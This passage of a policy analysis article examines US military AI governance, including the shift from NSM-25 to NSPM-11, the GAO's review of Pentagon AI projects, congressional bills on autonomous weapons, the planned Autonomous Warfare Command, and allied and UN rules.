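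Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that hit the right target, but that interest is weaker when a mistake harms strangers and the command can delay publishing its investigation, as happened after the strike on the school in Minab.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

NSM-25, the national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, came with a framework that listed forbidden uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could use it to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained people, and they had to warn readers clearly when they circulated intelligence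 based solely on AI output. The framework also required a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

For other uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, monitor it afterwards and train operators not to rely on it too much. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements in some circumstances.

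The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 and its associated guidance and sets out four "pillars". The first two are adopting AI faster and adapting commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers. The third is assurance that systems are reliable and controllable, meaning that someone can monitor and correct what they do. The fourth is accountability, which leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties.

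| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Agencies should use AI but first meet listed conditions for risky uses | Agencies should remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid use |
| Forbidden uses | A detailed list | Censoring speech, embedding ideological bias, unlawful surveillance |
| Civilian-casualty estimates | Allowed only with testing and trained oversight | No specific rule |
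| Nuclear decisions | A human in the loop | No specific rule |
| Testing | Detailed practices for high-impact uses | Required for AI systems generally, with methods to follow |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers, but it does not explain how the memorandum caused that dependence. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a top-secret clearance, and slow vetting is a more obvious reason why a department might have few suppliers. If so, NSPM-11's demand for faster access to several companies' models addresses a real problem, whether or not NSM-25 caused it.

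Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the plans to update policies and hire more technical experts, describing the changes in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* as a modernisation of defence and intelligence institutions. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the priority has shifted from cautious governance to speed.

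The critics are right that NSPM-11's public text gives people less specific protections than the old framework did. Telling agencies not to conduct unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance was already illegal. An analyst who refused to use AI in a particular way could cite a specific rule under the old framework, but NSPM-11 mostly refers her to existing law.

The old rules may have mattered less in practice, though. NSM-25 was still formally in force on 28 February 2026, when American missiles hit the school in Minab. Its framework required trained people to oversee any use of AI to estimate civilian casualties, but it is not known whether anyone at US Central Command used AI for that or checked the strike against the framework. People working from an outdated database could have bombed the school without breaking any of the rules on the list.

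### Suppliers, contracts and policies still to come

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether the approval requirement applies only to modifications. The fact sheet also applies it to disabling and degrading a system.

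The clause refers to a supplier's capability, not its intentions, and lets agencies use "contractual clauses or other means". A contract can forbid a cloud provider from switching off a server, but the provider would still be able to do it. Taken literally, the rule would exclude almost every service that a company runs from its own computers, including Starlink. Agencies will probably accept a contractual promise for most services and keep installed copies of the models they need most.

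The clause is harder to apply to a model's trained refusals, because an installed copy can decline a request without the supplier doing anything. NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to be "steerable", meaning that someone can shape their internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. The government could use this requirement to demand a version with fewer refusals.

Agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warns contractors. The agency may terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken its obligations, or for convenience, in which case the government normally pays for work already done. The policies are so broad that a company could breach them by building political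 bias into a model or by keeping the power to disable it. A single contract dispute should not count as a repeated pattern, but the memorandum does not specify how many incidents would.

An agency head may grant a waiver of up to one year if national security requires it, for instance to support an operation or test a product. The head must report the waiver to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. Waivers make sense, because the Pentagon took 220 days to stop using Claude and a sudden ban would have interrupted work during a war. But the memorandum does not require the agency to tell Congress, so the public may never learn that the government still depends on a company it has called unacceptable.

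The memorandum gave officials until 3 September to issue a classified annex and a policy on governing AI in national security systems. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for sensitive government networks, must write the policy with the White House budget office after consulting the heads of the intelligence agencies. Like NSM-25's annex, the new one is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it restores any of the old prohibitions or adds exceptions.

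Intelligence chiefs and the Pentagon had until 3 October to produce, among other things:

- a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with basic security practices
- standard methods for testing AI used in national security
- a training curriculum on what AI can and cannot do
- faster procedures for buying the newest models from several suppliers

Each intelligence agency must then align its own policies with the central policy and review them every year. Annual reviews help agencies keep up with new models but leave little time to put each policy into practice. If an agency spends nine months turning the central policy into procedures and training, its staff will use them for only three months before the next review.

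### The Government Accountability Office's ten projects

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a rare account of how teams inside the Pentagon apply the Pentagon's guidelines. It surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including software that identifies targets, processes surveillance and helps with tactical decisions. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, KJZZ reports.

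The tenets are six principles in a 2021 memo that emphasise oversight, verification and continuous monitoring. The GAO's Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they were not rules. Directive 3000.09 makes some of the same ideas binding for weapons, but a targeting tool outside the directive may be covered only by the memo. By contrast, the rules for AI-generated code that took effect in September are a formal instruction, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A Pentagon programmer therefore has a clearer duty to check AI-written code than the builder of a targeting tool has to plan how the tool will be monitored.

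Misaligned requirements matter because contractors build and test tools to meet the requirements. If the requirements omit monitoring, the finished tool may not record the data needed for it, and adding this later will cost more. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. A team that looks for risks should find some, so this is not necessarily a bad sign. The other four officials' teams may have had safer projects or may not have looked as hard.

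Even if the GAO had picked the projects at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. But the officials were describing their own work, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

The GAO's finding on staffing does not depend on the sample. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI Division in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026, and the GAO considered it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way. If the three staff divided these among themselves and did nothing else, they would have about two working days a year for each project. The division does not need to examine every project, because its role is to educate staff rather than approve projects, but officials told the GAO they wanted more access to people who understood the guidelines. The Pentagon agreed to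 address the shortage and to define the oversight body's duties more clearly, but it had done neither by 22 October.

The Pentagon has also weakened the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which could find problems later because it independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Contractors and the armed services would still test their own products, but they want those products to pass.

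In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, although Congress had established it by law. Gallego asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, had anyone assigned to civilian protection. A week later, he told NOTUS that Hegseth's office had not replied.

Hegseth has defended moving fast despite these gaps. In January he argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This could be true of a tool that drafts supply requests, where errors are easy to correct, but it is a poor argument for leaving testing posts empty, because a weapon that fails during a war does far more harm than one that testers reject beforehand. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes a more cautious view from Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US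 Special Operations Command. He can imagine AI choosing targets, provided people are confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has overseen military AI mostly by requiring the Pentagon to report on it. The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and makes it US policy that AI should not weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers under Directive 3000.09 and creates a committee to prepare for much more capable AI. None of these measures gives Congress a vote on a particular weapon, but a deputy secretary may hesitate to waive a review if a hostile congressional committee will hear about it.

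The dispute with Anthropic led to several bills in 2026, mostly from Democrats, including Adam Schiff, Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin, whose bill is called the AI Guardrails Act. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee put many of these ideas into its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act. Republicans, who control the committee, accepted text based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

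Liang explains that the draft would write the senior reviews into law and require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous systems. The systems would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds, so the new duties will have little effect unless Congress also restores the money.

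NOTUS reports that the draft would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would extend that standard from weapons to some decision-support software. The draft does not define the phrase. Its requirements for records and ways to intervene apply to the machine and do not specify how carefully a person must think before approving a target, so an officer who approves a target every ten seconds could comply with all of them.

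The draft would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, so a president who personally orders a launch may still be choosing from options that software has prepared. Another provision, by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study how AI affects essential military skills. The study could provide measurements that are missing from arguments about moral deskilling.

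S. 4697, a Senate bill published by govinfo, defines the "designated commander" of an autonomous weapon as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over it. That could be a four-star general who doesn't know about the weapon. Because either kind of authority is enough, it could also be an officer who manages an air-defence battery's personnel and supplies while another officer controls its fire. It would be more useful to define the commander as the officer who can order the weapon to stop.

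The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on 5 June. It would have the Pentagon address many of the same subjects when it updates the directive, but leave most of the details to the department. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, gave a reason for such flexibility when he told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date after six months. That is a fair objection to writing an accuracy threshold or a model's name into law, but a much weaker objection to a duty to keep records or report accidents, which would still make sense after the technology changed.

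### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. Project Agincourt, the team building the command, aims to have it partly operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November gives the team until 7 January to send the president a nominee for commander.

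The plan would mainly take authority from the armed services. Normally the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commanders use them in operations. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" over drones and robots, so it could have more say over purchases and training. The model is US Special Operations Command, which has its own budget and buys some of its own equipment. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started with $225 million in late 2025, and the Pentagon's 2027 request for it was about $54 billion.

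Vincent writes that establishing the command requires authorisation by law. However, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create a combatant command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need new legislation. Most likely, Trump can create the headquarters by himself but needs Congress to give it everything Hegseth wants. The November memo states that Hegseth can delegate "available authorities" if Congress does not act, but he can delegate only powers he already has.

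The Senate committee's draft would create a similar command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. Other combatant commands would use its forces in operations, so the commander in the Middle East would still decide whether to send a drone unit into battle. But the new command might train that unit and choose its software. If an update changed how the drones recognise tanks, that commander would need to know before the next mission. Otherwise both headquarters could act within their authority and still cause an accident, as with the lasers in Texas.

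A single command could reduce other accidents by giving drones from different services the same procedures and friend-or-foe signals. Giving it testing authority is more worrying, because a command judged by how quickly it fields drones would also help decide whether those drones are ready. That would make independent testers more important, but the Pentagon is cutting their office.

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

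British policy covers decision-support systems more clearly than Directive 3000.09 does. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets five ethical principles for military AI in general and requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, adds procedures and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. But "context-appropriate" is as vague as "appropriate levels" in the American directive. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined.

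NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021, including lawfulness, accountability, reliability and the ability to switch a system off. The principles are political commitments that each country applies under its own law. NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational headquarters in 2025, so officers from several countries may work on the same target under different national rules. A British officer might be required to record concerns when an American colleague is not. The commander needs to know whose rules apply before the officers disagree about a strike.

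The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on how an organisation uses a system, not on who made it. An army can use software to find people in drone footage without complying with the Act, but a police force that uses the same software to search for suspects must comply. Member states excluded military AI because defence and national security remain largely national responsibilities. The Act therefore does not regulate the use of AI in choosing military targets, although the laws of war still do.

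### The UN talks of November 2026

The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing additional rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

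The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest.

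About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks took place under an existing treaty that has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for an instrument. Some of them evidently approve of negotiations in principle but do not want a new treaty soon.

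The states that want a ban could negotiate it elsewhere, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get clearer rules, but the countries most likely to build the weapons could refuse to join. A treaty that included those countries might have wide exceptions for defensive systems like the American ones. Either way, rules limited to weapons that select and attack targets without further human action would not cover Maven.
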